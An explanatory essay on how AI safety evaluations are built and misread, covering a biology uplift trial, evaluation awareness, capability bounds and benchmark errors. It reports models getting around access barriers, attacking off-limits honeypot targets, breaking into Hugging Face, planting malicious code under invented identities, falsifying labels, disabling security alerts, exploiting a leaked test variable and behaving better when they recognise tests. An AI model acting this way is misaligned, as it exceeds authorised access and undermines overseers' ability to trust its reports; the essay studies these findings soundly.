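In biology, safety researchers worry that AI might help an untrained person make something dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when experiments go wrong. It is hard even for experts, whose accuracy on the questions without images is 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

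*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the Internet alone or the Internet and AI. The AI group could use o3 and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers had chosen these models for their results on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

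Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Together, they modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

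| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

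Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Their predictions implied that AI would multiply the chance of finishing by 2.25, which is still inside the trial's interval for that ratio. So they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI, but the trial doesn't rule out that AI more than doubles a small chance of success.

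Earlier steps were more informative because more people reached them. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. After seeing how few people had finished, they designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, though the data are also compatible with none.

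These results are for models from mid-2025. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and METR notes that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A trial that takes months is too slow to inform a release decision directly, but it can show evaluators how much weight to give the benchmarks they run on each new model.

The trial is also only an indirect measure of real-world risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or carry one project through from start to finish. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

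### Three explanations of a gap

When a high score doesn't lead to success elsewhere, the test may have measured the wrong thing. The model might have memorised the answers, or automatic tests might have accepted code that doesn't work. If so, the model should do worse on new items of the same kind, under the same conditions and with careful grading. Inadequate tests explain some of the gap in programming, because maintainers rejected some patches that passed the automatic tests but didn't solve the problem. For the biology benchmark, evaluators could check this by giving models and virologists new troubleshooting questions. If the models lost their lead, the original scores would have overstated even their ability to answer such questions.

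A second possibility is that the test measured a real property, but one narrower than the test's name suggests. For example, a model may be good at writing code that works but not at writing code that other people can maintain. Such a model should do well on new tests of whether code works, but its code should remain hard to maintain even when it knows the project's standards and can revise its work. Models might also rank differently on the two abilities. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models, which fits this explanation, though five models are too few to establish it. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* interprets the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a whole biological project.

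The third explanation is that the model has the ability, but something else gets in the way when people use the model. Removing the obstacle should close the gap without changing the model's weights. In METR's comparisons, each model submitted its patch without seeing a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually get feedback and revise. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the rejected patches. An evaluator could test this by giving the models the project's standards and the maintainers' comments, then asking the maintainers to review the new versions. If most were now acceptable, the missing feedback was the obstacle, but if the same faults remained, the narrower property would be the better explanation.

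Many things could have held novices back in the laboratory. They may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, and they need manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. If inexperience with AI was the main obstacle, people who used it more should have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of use and success at growing cells. This is weak evidence either way, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

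The DNA task suggests that the models themselves were part of the problem. They often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, although the researchers had chosen these models partly for their results on a benchmark of similar problems. Better manual skills would not have corrected these errors, but an expert might have noticed them or asked better questions. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is to untrained novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve.

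A third group that could text a human virologist would help separate these explanations. If this group did no better than people with only the Internet, the main difficulty would be the laboratory work or getting advice by text. If it did much better than the AI group, the virologist must be providing something that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as asking a novice the right questions or recognising a misunderstanding.

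How much a model helps people also depends on what they could do without AI. If a free video teaches a technique as well as a model does, access to the model will add nothing, however accurate its answers are. The virology benchmark could then measure the model's knowledge well and still not predict the trial's result.

These explanations have different consequences for safety. If the test measured the wrong thing, it needs replacing. If it measured a narrower property than its name suggests, the property needs a narrower name. An obstacle that limits performance outside the test can disappear even if the model stays the same, because users learn to work with the model and other developers build tools around it. METR gives this as a reason not to base a risk assessment on trials alone.

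## What safety evaluations estimate

Safety evaluators want to know how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, whether it ever does so under pressure, and how much harm it is able to cause. The first two questions concern propensity, and the third concerns capability.

The figures can differ greatly for one model. Suppose a security control gets in a coding agent's way in one task in a thousand, and the agent breaks a rule in 20% of those tasks and in 0.01% of the rest, which are routine. Its rate of rule-breaking in ordinary use is 0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 20%, or about 0.03%, while its rate in the worse situation is 20%. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give about 10%, which estimates neither rate. None of these figures measures how much damage the agent could do if it tried.

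### Rates, worst cases and potential for harm

To estimate how often a model does something in ordinary use, evaluators need tasks that resemble ordinary use, in roughly the right proportions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and risks of a model released that September, reports one such attempt. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another language model imitated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then checked Astra's reasoning for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

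The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the true reduction in the flag rate could be from about 30% to 70%. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 flags. The flags are only the monitor's judgments, and OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

Evaluators studying worst cases deliberately choose difficult situations. OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test starts just after a model has run into a barrier, such as an access error. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, where most tasks involve no such barrier.

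The worst case also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A harmful reply that appears in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so evaluators have to state how much effort the attacker is allowed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. It estimated that with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

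*How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were slowing them down and invented records. Each discovery proves that the behaviour is possible. But as Voudouris and colleagues point out, such a search covers a tiny set of situations, chosen because they might cause failures. It can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only when provoked in contrived situations from one that misbehaves readily.

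To measure the potential for harm, evaluators ask a model to carry out a harmful task in an isolated environment, usually with the safeguards off. If a test lets the model choose whether to attempt the task, the success rate depends on both willingness and skill. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym and planted an easier target that was outside the assigned task and off limits. In the second of two versions of this "honeypot" test, Sol attacked the planted target in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%, so about 89% of its attacks worked. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same generation, attacked in 19.7% of runs and succeeded in 9.9%, so about half of its attacks worked. Sol was both more willing and more skilled, but you can't tell this from the success rates alone. Astra never attacked the planted target, so the test doesn't show whether it could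 have succeeded.

A safety score that averaged all these results would depend on how many tests of each kind the developer happened to run. It would also hide which precautions a model needs, because a skilled model that behaves well could have the same average as a less skilled one that often breaks rules. The first needs protection against theft and misuse, while the second needs close supervision.

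### When a test finds no failures

The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work when a model never fails, so evaluators can ask instead which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

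With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is just under 1%. The evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

As with any score, related trials provide less information than independent ones. If the 300 trials are 30 runs of each of ten scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the upper bound is 26%.

Even a correct bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified a label, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015%. When the prompt left out this explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the bound.

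The difference can be much larger. Astra's honeypot result was perfect, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it in another simulation of difficult hacking problems, where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it invented identities and made honest contributions to a software project so that the project's developers would later accept its malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in only 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI acknowledges that the honeypot test covers just two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

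### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the observed failure rate is a mixture:

observed rate = (1 − q)r + qr′

Here q is the share of trials that the model recognises as tests, r is its failure rate on the trials it doesn't recognise, and r′ is its failure rate on those it does. Suppose the model fails 1% of all trials but never fails when it recognises a test, so r′ is zero. If it recognises 20% of the trials, r is 1%/0.8, or 1.25%. If it recognises 90%, r is 1%/0.1, or 10%.

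Running more trials doesn't correct this bias. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the observed rate has an upper bound of 0.01%, but if the model recognised 99% of the trials, r could still be as high as 1%. If it recognised all of them, we would learn nothing about r from the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a new model look safer than an old one. Suppose both fail 5% of trials when unaware and none when aware. If the old model recognises 20% of trials as tests and the new one 80%, their observed failure rates will be 4% and 1%.

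In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. If both models misbehaved equally often when unaware and never when aware, Astra would have only about 7% fewer flags than Sol. It had 53% fewer, and 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Awareness visible in their reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

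Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' results on the Respecting Warnings safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

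The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warning for an attack. These are only associations, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

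A single r′ is therefore too simple, because an aware model's failure rate depends on what it infers the evaluator wants. The study covers only six models, and Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match test cases with real ones. Still, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it overstated their failure rates.

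### Why it's hard to know how often models recognise tests

The easiest way to estimate q is to count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before an answer. This misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If the observed failure rate were 1% and the model never failed when it was aware of being tested, r would be 1.02% for a q of 2.3%, and 5% for a q of 80%. The right value of q could lie between the two, because a model that can identify a test may not be thinking about it while it works.

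Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. A summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that 6.5% of the model's turns showed only internal signs, 0.8% showed signs only in its writing, 0.3% showed both, and 9.4% were unclear. About 29% of whole transcripts showed internal signs.

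The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns with awareness in its writing | 1.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with internal signs | about 29% |
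| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex tasks with awareness in its reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts where awareness seemed to shape an action | 43% |

The last figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The same measure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without r′, nobody can correct the failure rate, even with an exact value of q.

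The value of q also changes with the test and the settings. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1% at the second-highest level of reasoning effort. Because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The problem may be worse in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

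The formula also doesn't account for which tests a model recognises. The most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and they may also offer the strongest incentives to misbehave. If so, the unrecognised trials would be milder than average, and their failure rate would underestimate the rate for the whole test.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

Evaluators can estimate the effect of awareness by changing it and measuring the change in the failure rate. A blogger did this in a quick forum experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice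 calls it very tentative.

The 34% may be too low an estimate of r, because the model could suspect a test even without the added line. If it did so in half of the runs and cheated in 7% of those, it would have to cheat in 61% of the rest to average 34% overall.

Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that this made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with little effect on other tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the experiment removed a safeguard that the model would still have in real use, and the result without suppression was about right.

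Test awareness also makes it harder to tell whether safety training worked. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models including o3 and o4-mini not to pursue goals covertly, and the rate of deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the models often recognised the tests, and that the researchers showed that this recognition partly caused the drop. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when the models think they are being tested.

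If training left r at 13% and the models never misbehaved when aware, the formula implies that they would have to recognise about 97% of the tests for awareness alone to bring the observed rate down to 0.4%. If they also recognised some tests before the training, the true r was above 13%, and the share would have to be even higher. So unless the models recognised almost all the tests, the training probably changed how they behave when unaware.

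Developers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters in practice. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, while Anthropic judged that it had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right about their own models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the rates of awareness are significant and that the awareness is not always visible in the model's writing.

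### Why capability scores are usually lower bounds

A model that builds a working attack in a test has shown that it can build one. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another evaluator might get the same model to succeed. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound for this reason. It lists extra prompting, further training, longer runs and different software around the model as ways to get higher scores. A model could also lower its score by deliberately concealing what it can do.

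A model that fails a task can succeed with more time or better tools, without any change to its weights. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel. Its first working attack took 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Experts then found that the version of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

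Refusals also lower scores. On a 60-question biology test about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score was 90%. These figures imply that Astra got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or deliberately left incomplete the other 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. Excluding all 16 would give 38/44, or 86%. The 90% is an upper limit for this test, since Astra might have got some of those 16 questions wrong.

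Evaluators can also test a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. This training changes the weights, but someone who stole the model could do the same. OpenAI used such a version for several harder biology tests and found little difference. When predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter, this version scored 0.45 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. When predicting how mutations affect a protein, they scored 0.35 and 0.40 respectively, against a threshold of 0.60. Refusals therefore probably didn't lower the scores much on these tests, though better tools or prompts might still have raised them.

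A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. In another biology test, each question listed five candidate proteins, only one of which worked. The models weren't supposed to know how many worked, but some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". A score that includes such successes can be higher than the model's real ability.

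### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on those flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

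On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. The statement was about how capable Astra might be, and OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for proof. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* made the stronger claim that Astra does meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

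Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This score was weaker evidence than it looked, because Astra may have read about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this test, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

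Tests of known flaws can't show that a model meets a definition based on unknown flaws, so the expert-led tests matter more. Besides carrying out the browser attack, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The experts supervised these runs for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas.

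These are two successes, but the first route to Critical requires success against "many" systems. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with Sol's 34, and its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra might have succeeded with more time or different tools, but its failures leave some doubt about how many well-protected systems it could break into.

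OpenAI attributes the change from August to September to additional evidence. But Astra was still in development, so the two statements may not describe exactly the same weights. Neither describes the product most customers use, which has extra safeguards and restricts advanced hacking.

### What real incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym problems. Astra was not involved. An incident like this disproves any claim that a developer's models never do such things, but it doesn't necessarily contradict an earlier test without failures. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 300 independent trials, yet it will fail about ten times in 10,000 real tasks.

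An incident may also show that the tests left out an important situation. OpenAI developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face attack, and in the test's first version, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. At that rate, ten independent runs in the same situation would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The figure shows that the behaviour was common under conditions that evaluators could have tested earlier, but it doesn't apply to normal use, because OpenAI had chosen the hardest problems and turned off the safeguards.

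Long tasks exposed a similar gap. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed because it was monitoring the model's use. It paused access, built new tests from what it had seen and strengthened the model before restoring access. Infobae reported another internal case that few evaluators would have thought of in advance. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took the instruction to cover security alerts too and turned them off.

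Incidents are a poor basis for estimating failure rates, because outsiders rarely know how many similar tasks went well or how many failures nobody noticed. Whether an incident happens also depends on which safeguards were running. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. The attack is therefore better evidence about the models than about the products customers were using.

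In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its environment might not be real. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence about real use. But UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their authorised task. A model that makes this mistake may behave in real use as it does in a test.

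A model's rate of misbehaviour in real use is (1 − s)r + sr′, where r is its rate when it thinks a situation is real, r′ is its rate when it thinks a situation is a test, and s is the share of real situations it mistakes for tests. Suppose r is 0.1%, r′ is 12% and s is 5%. The model will then misbehave in about 0.7% of real situations, seven times the rate an evaluator would expect from r alone.

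## How errors in tests and scoring are found and corrected

A model can fail an item it answered correctly, because the answer key may be wrong or the grading software may not recognise a correct answer. A model can also pass an item it couldn't otherwise have solved, for example because the answer was in its training data. In 2026, several audits found errors of these kinds in widely used benchmarks, and correcting them moved some scores by tens of points.

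### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model solves 95% of the items. If its answer never matches a wrong key, it will score 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. More generally,

score = (1 − w)p + wm

where w is the share of wrong keys, p is the share of items the model solves, and m is how often its answer matches a wrong key. When answers are open-ended, m is usually close to zero, because the model would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If the model had memorised the wrong answers, m would be 1 and the score would be 95.5%.

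Wrong answer keys cause a larger share of failures as models improve. The model in this example fails 14.5% of the items, and wrong keys cause 69% of those failures. For a model that solves half of the items, the same keys cause 18% of the failures. An evaluator who examines a very strong model's failures may therefore find mostly faulty items, even though 90% of the keys are right.

Epoch AI originally estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which left 338. The first reviewers evidently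 missed most of the errors, which is understandable because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose for all models and rankings stayed broadly similar.

Epoch was still trying to measure the same ability, so the new scores are corrections of the old ones, though the two versions are not quite the same test. An evaluator can regrade a model's old answer if only the answer key has changed, but the model has to answer again if the question has changed too, and the new question may be easier or harder. Results on the 203 unchanged problems would show whether something else, such as the harness, had also affected the scores.

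Auditors often look for items on which strong models disagree with the answer key. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tested models on a new set of mathematics problems and found four more wrong answers in the key. The problem writers changed three of them to GPT-5.5 Pro's answer and the fourth to something else. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check an item, but it doesn't show that the model is right. This method also misses any mistake that the models share with the key. An audit of Arabic benchmarks in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, but the report acknowledges that the audit could not detect defects in items that all the selected models answered "correctly".

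Sometimes reviewers cannot settle what the right answer is. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops its own models, checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several AI models, they accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not decide about the other 689, more than a quarter of the test. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

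Repairing test questions can introduce new errors. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. Audits can have bugs too, and *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists the bugs in its own audit, including one that the auditors introduced themselves and three they have not fixed.

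### Tests that reject correct code

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests as an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

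In about 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

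The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, slightly above the best published score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The actual limit seems to be higher, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible.

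### Leaked items

GPT-5.2 seems to have solved some of these tasks because its training data included information about the solutions. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included both the parameter and the software version that introduced it. Leaks like this, which researchers call contamination, raise scores. They are hard to avoid on SWE-bench because its problems come from public software projects.

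OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This shows that those tasks were in their training data, but not how much that raised their scores. A model might have solved a task without having seen it, or might have learned from a solution that it can't reproduce.

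Evaluators can estimate the size of the effect by comparing a model's scores on items its developer has access to with its scores on similar items the developer doesn't. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the problems and solutions for 28 items in the benchmark's hardest tier, while Epoch AI kept another 20 to itself. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others. A leak should have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and errors in this first version of the benchmark may not have been evenly divided between them.

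Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, expect leaks to affect easy items most, because specialists write the hard ones and these circulate less. But some tasks on SWE-bench Verified were hard mainly because their tests were unfair, and knowing the original solution helps most on those tasks. The unfair tests lowered scores and the leaks raised them, so nobody can tell from the 80.9% score alone whether it was too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, without publishing a corrected score.

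### Audits that look only at failures

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Experienced engineers, working separately, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

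Yet the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but the agents' review found only about 30 of these and the engineers' about 69, too few to explain all the passes. Leaks and lucky guesses may explain some of the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

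An audit that examines only failures will miss false passes. Suppose a model writes correct code for 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject 10 of its correct solutions and accept 10 incorrect ones. The errors cancel out, so its score of 70% is correct. An auditor who examines only the 30 failures will find the 10 rejected solutions and raise the score to 80%, making it less accurate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this weakness, because tests that are too lenient rarely make a model fail. Auditors can avoid the problem by also checking a random sample of passes, as METR did when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed.

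For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. For four of these, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They cut the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 202 questions to 116, and Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would alone raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, so the exclusions could account for the whole increase. Excluding faulty questions is reasonable, but any that Sol passed stayed in the test.

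Choosing questions to audit by one model's failures may also favour that model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was level with Sol at 47.0% before the audit and three points behind afterwards. With 116 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

Ansari and colleagues also found many errors in grading. In one problem, Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading software compared their form and gave no credit. In the three benchmarks built from public material, the experts attributed 148 of the 152 failures they examined to the questions, the keys or the grading.

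Sol's published score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% before repairing any questions and 87.5% afterwards, so most of the difference came from how they ran and graded the test. They didn't have the official answers, so their experts worked out new ones, and they covered only 56 of the 70 challenges. The 14 missing challenges are unlikely to explain the 50-point gap, because Sol would have scored about 66% on the full set even if it had failed all of them.

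Scoring errors vary greatly in size between benchmarks. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers about images that the official scoring had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of these answers were acceptable, and counting them raised the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On one set of chart questions, the correction was practically zero. The audit did not recheck answers marked correct, so it could only raise scores.

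In all these cases, the evaluators had a clear idea of what a correct answer was, but the grading didn't match it. Changing the grading corrected the estimate of the same quantity they were already measuring.

### How should cheating count?

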